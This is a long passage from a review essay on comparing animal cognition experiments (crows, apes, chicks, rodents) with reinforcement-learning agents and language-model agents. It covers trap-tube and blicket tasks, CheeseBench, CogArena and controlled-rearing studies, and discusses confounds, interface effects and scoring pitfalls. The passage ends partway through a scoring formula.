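The 39% figure understates how well the crows did. They needed about seven objects to get the food from the wide tube and only two from the narrow one, so a crow that started with the wide tube made many more drops that counted as wrong. On the first drop of each trial, the crows chose the narrow tube 56% of the time, which isn't clearly different from chance.

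Those crows had twelve objects, enough to get the food from either tube. Logan and colleagues provided only four, so a crow that used the wide tube got no food. Four of six crows then learned to prefer the narrow tube, and three of those four switched when the wide tube became the only one that worked. The first group may have failed partly because they had little reason to choose carefully.

In the U-tube test, the food floats in a tube too narrow for stones. The crow has to drop stones into a wider tube nearby, which is connected to the narrow one by a hidden pipe. A second wide tube has no such connection, and coloured marks distinguish the two wide tubes. Children reliably solve this from about age eight. All four crows tested by Jelbert and colleagues failed, as did all but one of those tested by Logan and colleagues.

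The successful crow, Kitty, failed when the experimenters removed the colours and exposed the pipe, so she had probably just learned which colour led to food. The other crows failed this version too, but they rarely bent down to look at the pipe, so the test may not show much about what they would have done with that information.

Logan and colleagues also let crows drop equally heavy solid and hollow objects onto a platform that tipped under enough weight. Both kinds worked equally well, but the crows, including some that had never used the water tubes, chose solid objects 95% of the time. Their preference for solid objects in the tubes, one of their best results, is therefore poor evidence that they knew which ones would raise the water level.

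### Understanding, association or feedback

In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), the psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that chimpanzees notice which events go together and act on this, but never explain those events by things they can't see, such as gravity or force. Povinelli and Derek Penn later extended the argument to other animals. On their view, evolution may have prepared animals to pay attention to useful features like gaps and holes, so an animal that learns only about appearances could behave much as if it understood physics.

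Learned associations alone don't easily explain some results. The rook and the chimpanzee that passed both C and D had to respond in opposite ways to the same pair of holes. The apes learned about a gap in a string but not about a nearly identical gap on a lid. *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar difference in crows, which quickly learned which objects worked in water but didn't learn to choose between the same kinds of object when their link with food was arbitrary rather than causal.

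Apes have also passed a test in which they don't move the food, so they get no feedback from pulling or pushing. The experimenter hides food under one of two cups and slides each cup across a different hole in a table. A transparent sheet covers one hole, and the other is open. Food under the cup that crossed the open hole would have fallen through, so it must be under the other cup. Apes chose that cup more often than chance, even on the first trial. They did not do so when the experimenter opened the hole only after moving the cups, although the table looked the same at the moment of choice. An ape that simply avoided cups next to open holes would have made the same choices in both versions.

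Penn and Povinelli's idea of prepared learning can explain some of this. Animals may learn about a real string more easily than about a picture of one because natural selection has made them attend to things they handle. But the idea can explain almost any pattern of success and failure unless it specifies in advance which features animals are prepared to notice.

Other results are hard to reconcile with causal understanding. Most of the rooks failed C and D, and the crows that had mastered one trap didn't recognise another. In an experiment that Taylor describes, crows learned to push a platform with their beaks to release food. The experimenters then moved the platform out of reach and provided heavy and light objects. The crows dropped objects onto the platform but showed no preference for the heavy ones, although the light ones couldn't trigger it. They apparently knew that something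 had to touch the platform, but not that it had to land with enough force.

Causal explanations can also become too flexible, as the U-tube test shows. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that crows fail it because the hidden pipe contradicts what they understand about water. If success with sand and water is evidence of causal understanding, and failure with the U-tube is too, it is hard to say what result would count against such understanding. Jelbert and colleagues also offer another possible explanation, that the birds struggled to watch two tubes at once.

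Seed and colleagues propose a middle position, in which some animals represent physical properties such as solidity and continuity without having a human-like theory of why they matter. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. At least a few individuals seem to know more than what a rewarded apparatus looks like, but there is no good evidence that any of them reason about gravity or force. Taylor thinks it's too early to conclude that crows can't do so, because small changes to a task have often turned failures into successes.

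### Tool tasks in the Animal-AI arena

The Animal-AI Testbed contains 126 tool-use tests. Crosby and colleagues adapted them from string-pulling, trap-tube and swing-door tasks, and from Köhler's experiments in which chimpanzees used boxes to reach bananas. The agent can't grip anything, so it has to solve the tests by pushing objects.

For string-pulling, a long block with a hooked or U-shaped end replaces the string. Food lies in a death zone, where the agent can't go, with the hooked end of the block behind the food. The agent pushes the other end, and the hook drags the food out. In the arena version of the trap-tube, a pushable block replaces the stick. The agent has to move the food with the block, and pushing in the wrong direction leaves the food out of reach.

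The competition entries failed almost all of these tests. The hand-written program that steered towards food passed 0.8% of them, or 1 in 126. Entries with a higher overall score than that program averaged 3.4% on these tests, and the best score was 9.5%. Unlike the tests about amounts of food, these tests are hard to pass by accident, so an agent that reliably passed them would probably have learned something about moving one object with another.

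Failing these tests is much less informative, because children found them hard too. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* included four tasks from the causal reasoning level, and the average child did poorly on all of them. The two best agents did about as badly as the average child on the two hook tasks, and worse on the other two, which involved pushing blocks to get food that was out of reach.

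One problem with the hook tasks was that the hook was too large for the children to see the whole scene at once. To drag the food out, they had to turn their backs on it and push, or watch it while reversing into the block. Either way, the food didn't steadily approach them as it does when a child pulls a real string. The arena removes much of the feedback that crows seem to rely on, so it may test planning more strictly than ordinary string-pulling does.

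It also adds the difficulty of controlling a loose block. In a task from another level, children and agents only had to push a box to knock food off a post, and both did badly. A useful control would have the agent push the same block along the same path with no wrong direction to avoid. An agent that failed this would need more practice with blocks before its choices in a trap task could be evidence of how well it reasons about causes.

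### Blicket detectors

A blicket detector is a machine that lights up or plays a sound when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Developmental psychologists use it to study how children work out causes. Blickets need not look different from other objects, so the child has to learn which objects are blickets from what the machine does.

Edwards, Rottman and colleagues (2014), in *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, tested capuchins with a machine that lit up and made sounds when certain objects were placed on it. When the machine also delivered food, the monkeys put objects on it without prompting and learned which ones worked. When they learned about the machine from lights and sounds alone, they did not test new objects. The monkeys could learn from the results of their actions, but they showed no sign of experimenting just to find something out.

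The test suits language-model agents because it needs almost no motor skill. At each turn, the agent names the objects to put on the machine, and the software reports whether the machine lit up. The agent has to choose its own experiments, which a written question about causes wouldn't require.

Suppose there are four objects and any single blicket activates the machine. The agent can find every blicket by testing the objects one at a time. But if the machine needs two blickets at once, all four tests will fail, and a careless agent will conclude that there are no blickets. An agent can find them only by testing combinations.

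An agent may give a wrong answer because it ran poor experiments or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good ones. To tell which, the experimenter can give the agent a complete record of well-chosen tests and ask it to identify the blickets. If it succeeds with this record but fails when it has to choose the tests itself, its main problem is exploration.

### When the agent has read about the experiment

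A language model has almost certainly been trained on Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher, and probably on descriptions of the trap-tube that include the solution. If it suggests dropping stones into a pitcher or pushing food away from a hole, it may be repeating its training data. Crows tested in a laboratory don't have this advantage, though a person who had read the same texts would.

Changing the names is a weak remedy. If blickets are called something else, the model can't match that word, but it may still recognise a machine that lights up for some objects and not for others.

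A better approach is to change the problem so that the well-known answer is wrong. The pitcher could contain sand, or the only available stones could float. In a trap-tube, the food could be too big to fall through the hole, and the exit that avoids the hole could be plugged. In a simulated arena, the experimenter could make loose objects fall upwards, so that only a trap in the roof would catch the food. The agent would need a chance to see how objects move before choosing.

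Some of these alterations come from the animal literature, so a model's training data may include them as well. New combinations are safer, and the experimenter should keep them unpublished until testing is over.

An altered task may also be harder just because it is strange. To check for this, the experimenter needs a second altered version that is equally strange but keeps the familiar answer. For example, the food could be too big for the hole while the plug blocks the other end. An agent that passes this version but fails the one with the reversed answer is probably relying on the familiar solution. If it fails both, the unusual set-up may have confused it, so the experimenter can't attribute the failure to what the agent has read.

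## Language-model agents on animal tests

A language model usually starts an animal test with no practice at controlling a body, and it can act only through an interface to the task. Changing details of that interface can affect the score as much as changing the model.

### From observation to action and back

An observation might be a picture from a camera on the agent's simulated body, a written description, or a map drawn in letters and symbols. The interface software puts it into a prompt, along with the rules and usually some record of earlier steps. The model replies with commands, such as "turn left", and the software includes their results in the next prompt.

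The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can use only the history the software resends. If that history covers only the last five steps, the model may fail a memory test because of the software. A badly formatted command can also leave the agent standing still, even if the model chose the right direction.

Experimenters can pause a simulation while a language model replies, which gives the model time that an animal doesn't get. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Claude plays robotics*, when they tested language models on legged robots at Anthropic. Controlling such a robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands per second, but most models needed 2 to 8 seconds to answer a text prompt. Without the pause, the robot would have fallen over before the first reply.

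### The 2024 study in the Animal-AI arena

*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. Each model had three trials at each of the 40 Testbed tasks that children had played in the earlier comparison.

The models had three commands. Go moved the agent forwards or backwards by a chosen distance, Turn rotated it by a chosen angle, and Think let the model reason in writing without moving. The software carried out each reply, called a script, then returned one picture and the agent's remaining health. The model could see all its earlier pictures and scripts from the same attempt, and it could send at most 30 scripts.

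The prompt contained much more information than an animal gets before a test. It included the colours of the food, a warning that the lights might go out and a suggestion to look behind. It also included the fact that transparent walls block movement, so lack of experience with such walls would not excuse a model that kept walking into one.

Children did better than the models overall. The models passed some of the tasks on food retrieval and preferences, but only a few on the later, harder levels. They did not outperform the ten best entries from the 2019 competition on any level. Each model had only 12 trials per level, so a single lucky pass raised its score on that level by 8 percentage points. The study also had no randomly moving agent for comparison, which makes the few passes on the harder levels difficult to interpret.

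In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, with pictures, commands and comments from a successful run through a practice level. They tested this only on the first three levels, because the models had done badly on the rest. GPT-4o improved on two levels and Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse on two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly worse on one and better on another. With so few trials, these mixed results could easily be due to chance.

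### Food that never appears in the picture

A model could fail these tasks without misunderstanding anything about physical objects. Suppose the food is directly to the agent's right, outside its view. The model sees no food, so it commands a 180-degree turn to the right. The arena carries this out in 30 small steps, and halfway through, the food is straight ahead. A child making the same turn would see the food cross the screen, but the model gets only one picture, at the end of the turn, when the food is to its left and out of view again.

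A more careful model would turn 90 degrees at a time. Failing to do so is a flaw in how the model searches, but it is very weak evidence about whether the model expects a hidden object to stay where it was.

Aiming was also harder for the models than for children. The arena rounds every turn down to a multiple of 6 degrees, so a model that correctly judges the food to be 29 degrees to its right will turn only 24. If the food is 20 units away, the agent will pass about 1.7 units to one side and miss a ball one unit across. It can stop halfway and aim again, as the prompt recommends for distant food. However, the prompt also forbids turns of less than 25 degrees, so a 6-degree correction requires turning 30 degrees one way and then 25, rounded down to 24, back the other way, which uses two of the 30 scripts. Children also turned in 6-degree steps, but they saw the result of each step, and only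 the time limit restricted how many they could take.

Mecattaf and colleagues observed many near misses of this kind. They suggested letting models act one step at a time, or training them on simple navigation before the test. An easier check would be to send the models several pictures from each turn and see whether their scores rise.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models, so the study shows only what models from mid-2024 could do through this interface. The closest newer evidence comes from Berman and colleagues' experiments with a simulated four-legged robot. The language model chose the robot's speed and direction from camera images, and a separate program handled its walking. One of the eleven tasks resembles a detour test, because the robot can see its goal but invisible walls block the direct path. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% on it, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7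 scored 3%.

Both scores are poor, but the difference between them may not mean much. Each model had 100 trials across all the tasks, or about nine per task if Berman and colleagues divided them evenly. The walls were also completely invisible, so the model had to work out from its lack of progress that something was in the way, whereas an animal can feel a transparent barrier.

The same researchers gave several models control of a real robot dog, which started facing away from a table marked with a large blue X. All the models turned the robot until the table came into view and then steered towards it, but older models often let the robot drift to one side and miss the table, sometimes while reporting that it was getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards the table's reflection in a glass door until the researchers stopped the robot.

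### Nine rodent experiments drawn in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine rodent experiments into grids of text characters. It first appeared in April 2026, and Bugaud has since revised it. The table describes the original tasks and gives Bugaud's estimates of the success rates for trained rats or mice.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a platform hidden under the water | 85% |
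| Barnes maze | Find the escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal by the right corridor | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the arm with the reward | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without going back to any | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | Wait, then choose the option it wasn't shown before | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever | 90% |
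| Shuttle box | Change compartments when a signal warns of a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | Spend more time in the chamber where it got rewards | 75% |

In the text versions, an arrow marks the agent's position and direction. The model can move forwards, turn left, turn right or stay put, and it can give up to eight commands in one reply. It also writes itself a note of up to 500 characters, which the software returns with the next prompt. The standard version shows the whole maze from above. The other two show either the part of the grid around the agent or a rough first-person scene drawn with text characters.

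All nine tasks use the same prompt, which instructs the model to maximise reward but doesn't specify what earns it, so the model has to find out by trying things. This is much closer to a rodent's situation than the long list of instructions in the 2024 study. But the prompt also describes the setting as a "behavioral experiment" and advises the model to track its position and test hypotheses. A model trained on text about rodent research might well recognise an eight-arm maze.

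The table gives each frontier model's average across the nine tasks, with some points of comparison. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

| Player | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rodent reference | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% |
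| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random action | 38.0% |
| Simple reinforcement learning program | 31.2% |

The largest improvement was on the radial arm maze, which tests working memory. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 100% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 90%, while no open-weight model exceeded 10%. The frontier models may have relied on their notes, since a list of visited arms would remove much of the need to remember them. But the open-weight models could write notes too, so being able to keep a list wasn't enough to solve the task.

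The results were the opposite in the shuttle box, where most frontier models avoided the shock in only 10% to 40% of trials, although Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 60%. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 95%, and the simple reinforcement learning program, which scored zero in every maze, reached 100%.

Bugaud suggests that frontier models are more cautious about acting before they understand the rewards. Another possibility is that they had less practice, with 10 trials per view compared with about 50 for the open-weight models. If models keep their notes between trials, early mistakes would make up a larger share of the frontier models' trials. Running every model for the same number of trials would help separate these explanations.

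### Did Claude Opus 4.7 beat the rodents?

The headline comparison has three problems. First, some of the tests leave out the difficulty that made them useful with animals. In the Morris water maze, a rodent can't see the platform and has to learn its position from landmarks around the pool. In the text version, a symbol marks the "hidden" platform on the grid. Bugaud wrote a program that looks for a visible goal and takes the shortest path to it. It succeeded every time without learning anything. A model that passes may therefore be reading the platform's position off the grid rather than remembering it. The goal is also visible in the star maze. An obvious control would be to remove the symbol and see which models still improve from trial to trial.

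The rodent figures are also very rough. No rats or mice did these versions of the tasks, and Bugaud estimated the percentages from published learning curves. Many of the original experiments measured something else, such as path length or number of errors, so Bugaud had to guess how often the animals would have met a pass mark. The shuttle-box figure of 70% comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while sedentary rats in the same study reached about 53%. The software's page for *CheeseBench* lists the same nine percentages but links several of them to different studies. It links the shuttle-box figure to the tenth training session of one study, whereas the paper links it to the fifth session of another.

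These estimates describe animals after several training sessions, while the models started without practice on the tasks. This puts the models at a disadvantage, although it is impossible to say how large.

The third problem is the way Bugaud calculated the averages. Each model attempted every task in all three views, and only its best view counted. Some of that advantage is just luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% in every view and it has 10 trials in each. It will score above 70% in some views and below it in others, and the highest of the three scores will usually be too high. If F(k) is the chance of k or fewer successes in ten trials, the expected best score is

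(1/10) × Σ [1 − F(k)³], summed from k = 0 to 9,

which comes to about 82%. A model with a true rate below the rodent reference would therefore tend to score above it.

This bonus is larger when there are fewer trials per view. With 50 trials per view, which was typical for the open-weight models, a true rate of 70% would give an expected best score of about 75%. GPT-4.1 had only three trials per view, so a true rate of 40% would give an expected best score of about 63%. The scoring rule therefore exaggerates the frontier models' lead over the open-weight ones and inflates GPT-4.1's score the most.

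Part of the gain may be real, because one view could be much easier for a model to read than another. But the rodent reference doesn't use the best result from three mazes. According to Bugaud, counting only the view from above lowers the models' averages by about 5 to 15 points. This would put Claude Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, so it could be above or below the rodent reference. The other three models that beat the reference would probably all fall below it.

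CheeseBench gives good evidence that frontier models can handle tasks the open-weight models couldn't, though it doesn't establish that any model matches rodents. On the radial arm maze, a model with a true success rate of 10% would have almost no chance of succeeding ten times out of ten, even with three views to choose from.

### How much the interface changes a score

Bugaud also tested one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different interface settings. In each row of the table, only one setting differs from its standard value.

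| Setting | Average success |
|---|---|
| Number of past steps shown | 1: 57%; 3: 47%; 5: 31%; 10: 27% |
| Maximum actions per reply | 1: 29%; 4: 52%; 8: 46%; 16: 20% |
| Prompt | Standard: 47%; shortened: 36%; with example runs: 30%; asking for step-by-step reasoning: 32% |

The same model's score thus ranged from 20% to 57%, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst frontier models. Committing to 16 actions at once probably lowered the score because the model couldn't correct itself along the way, as with a half-turn in the Animal-AI arena. A longer history also lowered the score, which is more surprising. Bugaud suspects that the model had trouble picking out the useful steps, and that it relied more on its own notes when it could see only one step.

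Scores varied even between runs of what should be the same set-up, so the interface doesn't explain all of this variation. The table includes three runs with the standard settings of five past steps, eight actions and the standard prompt, and they scored 31%, 46% and 47%. A fourth run, for another comparison, scored 41.5%. Differences of 10 or 15 points in the table could therefore be noise. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the full range of 37 points, or for the steady fall as the history gets longer. It isn't known whether frontier models are equally sensitive to these settings, because Bugaud varied them only for the small model, to save money.

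How the software presents the maze can matter just as much. In *SpatialBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which squares were connected, and 34% when the maze was drawn in text characters. A drawn maze may be harder because the model reads text as a sequence, in which two squares that touch vertically are a whole row apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 78% of the mazes when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and none when it didn't. The same request seemed to lower the small model's score in CheeseBench, so no prompt is best for every model and task.

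*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) tested leading models with text and images and found that they performed close to chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. On important navigation tasks, models that accept images did no better than chance even when shown a map of the environment. The CheeseBench scores suggest that models have since become much better at reading maps, at least simple ones drawn in text.

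Many animals track their position as they move, and some interfaces do this for the model. Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, compared people, mice and OpenAI's o1-mini on the same design of branching maze. The mice had explored it in complete darkness, looking for water. People played a virtual version in which they could see only one and a half squares ahead. Mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards in an hour, and people collected 16.4.

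The prompt told o1-mini only what was in front of it, behind it and on either side, and the model collected no rewards at all. When the researchers added its coordinates and the direction it was facing, it collected a few rewards in 600 steps. The model also had a full record of its observations and actions, so in principle it could have worked out its position by counting its steps and turns. The coordinates did that bookkeeping for it, which suggests that poor tracking of its own position was part of the problem. (The 600 steps took about seven hours, after which the record had become too long for the model to read.)

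Berman and colleagues found something similar with newer models. When they gave the models steering the robot dog a compass reading, performance improved in every set-up they tested. Coloured depth maps made little difference, though they contained much more information about the surroundings. The models were apparently limited more by not having the robot's heading than by a lack of visual detail.

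A simple pointing tool had an even larger effect on models controlling a robot arm. The model could move a small cross over the image from the gripper's camera, and the tool reported what object was there and how far away it was. On ten kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 50 trials (6%) without the tool and 16 of 50 (32%) with it. Judging by the 6% alone would probably underestimate how well the model could plan the movement, since much of its trouble came from locating things precisely.

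Changing the interface can also change which model scores best. On the same tasks with the same robot dog, replacing the forward view with a view from behind and above raised Claude Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

### Working through the same screen as people

One way to reduce such differences is to have the agent use the same equipment as human participants. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) does this with ten psychology experiments that run in a web browser. The agent sees the page, reads the instructions, and clicks or presses keys. CogArena covers human psychology more broadly than animal cognition, but its foraging task is based on a well-known problem in animal behaviour.

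In that task, the agent harvests a patch that gives less and less reward, and has to decide when to move to a new one. It earns nothing while it travels. According to the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave when its current rate of reward falls below the average for the whole environment. Longer journeys lower that average, so the forager should stay longer in each patch.

Fernandez and colleagues scored each session on whether the agent finished the experiment, how accurate it was, and whether its choices showed patterns that people reliably produce. In the foraging task, one such pattern is staying longer in one place when travel takes more time or effort. An agent could finish the task and collect a reasonable reward without doing this, so a completion score alone would not show the difference.

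The main study used four inexpensive models, with ten sessions per model on each experiment. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed every completion check. In most of the others, the agent declared the experiment finished too early. A program that pressed random keys completed every session, so finishing is not evidence of much ability. But an agent that stops early may leave too little data to measure anything else.

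None of the four models foraged well. They stayed in the patch on 96% of decisions, and none of the 32 sessions with enough data showed the expected effect of travel cost. All four had lower overall scores on this task than the random program, which left patches more often. Their failure seems to reflect a weakness in decision-making, because the task doesn't depend on fine movements or fast reactions.

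The scores on a motion task are much less informative. People watch 200 moving dots for two seconds and judge the main direction of the coherent movement. The agents used the same web page but received only one still picture per step, which contains no movement. Gemini 3 Flash still beat chance in nine of its ten sessions, so it must have received some clue to the direction, but it isn't clear what that clue was.

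Fernandez and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed the pictures by repeating four experiments with only the text of the page. Scores fell by 31% to 53%. They fell by 49% on a task about spotting fraudulent emails, even though the emails were still available as text. The agents had apparently been using the pictures partly to navigate the page, so removing the pictures tested more than the ability to see the stimuli.

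A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did considerably better on some tasks. It showed all the expected patterns in a test of recognising pictures it had seen before, where the four cheaper models had averaged 0.235 out of 1. It scored 0.636 on the patterns in the foraging task, while they averaged 0.166. The cheaper models' weaknesses are therefore a poor guide to what language-model agents in general can do.

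GPT-5.6 Sol did each experiment only once, however, and the other models' results often varied widely between sessions. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model showed none of the expected patterns in some sessions and at least a partial sign of them in others. People haven't yet done CogArena's versions of the experiments. The human figures come mostly from the original studies, some of which used different pictures, timings or numbers of trials, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how agents compare with people doing the same versions.

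## Giving animals and machines the same experience before the test

An animal's or a machine's score on a test depends partly on its past experience. A crow given a trap-tube test has handled objects all its life, and natural selection shaped its ancestors before that. A reinforcement learning agent may have had 25 million steps of practice in a fenced square, while a language model has learned from a large part of the internet. If the crow does better than the agent, it may be better at learning about causes, or it may just have had more useful experience.

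In two-choice tests, people usually learn what to do in seconds and mice take days, as Guimarães and colleagues point out. But in their branching maze, both species learned within about an hour. The change probably reflects how well each task suits the species rather than how fast mice can learn. Mice naturally find their way through dark tunnels, and people have had years of practice at picking one of two answers.

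This argument from unequal experience is hard to answer with more tests, because it applies to each new test too. Researchers can instead control what the animal and the machine experience beforehand, as Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and colleagues at Indiana University have done with newly hatched chicks.

### Raising chicks and agents in the same chamber

*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) says that a fair comparison of learning requires the animal and the machine to be raised in the same environment and take the same test. Most laboratory animals can't be raised in the same environment as a machine because they need a parent, but chicks can because they look after themselves from hatching.

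The researchers incubate the eggs in darkness. After hatching, they use night-vision goggles to move each chick to its own chamber, a white plastic box 66 cm long and 42 cm wide (*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*). Two of the walls are screens, which show the only objects the chick ever sees. For the first days it sees a single object and becomes attached to it, like the chicks that Chiandetti and Vallortigara raised with a real one. In the test, the familiar object appears on one screen and a new object on the other, and the chamber records where the chick spends its time. A computer runs and scores hundreds of trials per chick, so no experimenter's posture can give away the answer.

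The researchers then use a video game engine to build a copy of the chamber with the same proportions, colours and textures. They call this copy a digital twin. During training, an artificial agent sees the same object there that the chick saw, and it then takes the same test as the chick.

### The Newborn Embodied Turing Test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a person talking to it can't tell it from a human. In a Newborn Embodied Turing Test, an agent passes if it behaves like a newborn animal raised in the same surroundings. Garimella and colleagues built one to test object segmentation, the ability to separate an object from its background.

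Thirty-five chicks each spent five days with one rotating object in front of one background picture. The object and background always appeared together, so a chick could not use how often they occurred to tell where one ended and the other began. In the test, the familiar and new objects appeared on all combinations of three backgrounds. The table shows the expected choices of a subject that has learned to approach the object and of one that has learned to approach the background.

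| Familiar object on | New object on | Approaches the object | Approaches the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar background | New background | Familiar object | Familiar object |
| New background | Familiar background | Familiar object | New object |
| Familiar background | Familiar background | Familiar object | No preference |
| New background | New background | Familiar object | No preference |

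The chicks clearly spent more time with the familiar object in all four cases. They also recognised it when it was turned by 30 or 60 degrees.

The agents had simulated chick bodies that could move forwards and backwards, turn, and tilt their heads. Chicks are drawn to their object without training, so the researchers used a reward as a substitute for this attraction. At each step, the reward equalled the fraction of the agent's view that the object filled. The agents learned with PPO for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the researchers switched learning off for the test. There were 30 agents of each type, five for every combination of object and background.

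Nearly all the agents learned to approach the object, but none passed the test. The basic agents performed at chance whenever both objects had the familiar background or both had new ones, matching the prediction in the table for a subject that approaches the background. Garimella and colleagues tried larger vision networks, memory, a simulated retina that responds to movement, and ten times as much training, but the agents still associated the object with its background.

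Garimella and colleagues also gave some agents vision networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of images or video, including Segment Anything, a model made to separate objects from backgrounds. These agents had the benefit of far more visual experience than any chick, but they failed too. Parts of the networks did pick out the object correctly. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents struggled to discover which of the available features to act on.

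The reward may partly explain this result. During training, agents got equally close to the object, and so earned the same reward, whether they headed for the object or the background. The chicks faced the same ambiguity but all headed for the object, so they must have started with something the agents lacked. One candidate is a tendency to treat things that move together as a unit, which human infants use before they can separate objects by colour or shape. The simulated retina was meant to imitate this tendency, but it wasn't enough.

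### Networks that matched the chicks

Machines have done much better at recognising an object from a new angle, at least when they don't have to move. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) found that reinforcement learning agents were still far below newborn chicks at object recognition. But *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) found that networks that only had to process images could reach the chicks' level.

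The chicks in this comparison spent their first week with one object that turned through only 60 degrees. In their second week they recognised it from 11 new viewpoint ranges, even though changing the angle could alter the image more than changing the object. The machines were vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Researchers generally think these networks need enormous amounts of data.

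Pandey and colleagues had a simulated agent wander around a copy of the chamber and record 80,000 images for each of the chicks' four rearing conditions. At ten images a second, each set covers a little over two hours. The network learned without labels by making its internal representations of images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other more alike, which works because consecutive images usually show the same thing.

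To test the network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the network's output. When the classifier had examples from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, the transformers matched or beat the chicks on the remaining one. When it had examples from only one range, they did about as well as the chicks. Convolutional networks, an older design with a built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of an image belong together, scored 7.3% higher than the transformers. *Parallel development of object recognition* also reports that deep networks learned to recognise objects from new views, as the chicks did.

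The machines had an advantage over the chicks because their classifier learned from labelled images of both objects. A chick gets no labels and first sees the new object during the test. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which beat chance, but that is a weaker result than matching the chicks.

It's also unclear which learner needed more data. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's visual system could learn from about 430,000 images in its first day, if it learns ten times a second and the chick sleeps half the time. Over a week this comes to about 3 million images, compared with the network's 80,000. But the network went through its images 100 times, or 8 million presentations in total. The network therefore looks more efficient if we count distinct images, and the chick does if we count learning steps.

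A stricter comparison would also look at where the chicks fail. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. A network that recognised the drawings after the same upbringing would outscore the chicks, which would be evidence that it learned differently from them.

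The successful networks only had to produce output that a classifier could use to tell the objects apart, while the agents that failed had to find that information themselves and use it to decide where to go. The two sets of experiments also tested different skills, but together they suggest that part of the gap between chicks and agents lies in how they use what they see. V-JEPA 2 had a similar weakness, as its predictions hardly used the information it held about the contents of a closed box.

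### Chicks raised with contrary evidence

Controlled rearing can also test how much an animal's behaviour depends on experience. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with an object that moved around a virtual room where nothing ever hid it. In the test, two screens rose from the floor. On some trials the object went behind one of them, and on others a screen slid in front of the object and carried it to one side.

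The object then stayed hidden for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had moved. The trials with a moving screen resemble the simpler invisible displacement test that dogs pass, because the object stays with whatever hides it.

In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a natural world, where an object that went behind one of two screens always came out from behind the same screen. Four others grew up in an unnatural world, where it always came out from behind the other screen. Both worlds were perfectly predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events. During the test the object stayed hidden, so the chicks could not learn anything new.

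All eight chicks searched mainly behind the screen where the object had disappeared, including the four for whom this had been wrong every time. Four chicks is a small group, but each did enough trials to show a clear preference. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and that contrary evidence doesn't easily change it.

A simpler explanation of the second experiment is that chicks go to where they last saw the object. That rule wouldn't have worked in the first experiment when a screen carried the object away, although that experiment used different chicks. Under either explanation, the chicks in the unnatural world failed to learn a very regular pattern. Wood and colleagues didn't put machines in these worlds, but a system that learned only from regularities in what it saw should have searched behind the opposite screen. That choice would have been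 correct in that world but would have made the system look as if it lacked object permanence.

Giving a machine and a chick the same images doesn't give them the same starting point. Before a chick can see, waves of activity sweep across its retina. These waves hold together and travel along connected paths, much as objects do, and Wood and colleagues suggest that they prepare the brain to expect objects to persist. If so, the chick starts a kind of training before the experimenters can control anything. Later experience still matters, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence.

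### Mouse vs. AI

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the 2025 machine learning conference NeurIPS that gave mice and AI agents the same task and scenery but not the same experience before the test. A mouse runs on a foam ball that floats on air, with its head held still, while screens around it show a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and moving shadows. A grey target appears up to 30 degrees to the left or right, and the mouse gets water if it reaches the target within five seconds. The agents move through the same landscape and see it as a small greyscale picture.

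The competition tested whether an agent could still find the target when the scene looked different. Entrants could train their agents in normal conditions and in fog, but they didn't see three further visual changes that the organisers used in the test. The score was

Score = (A + M)/2

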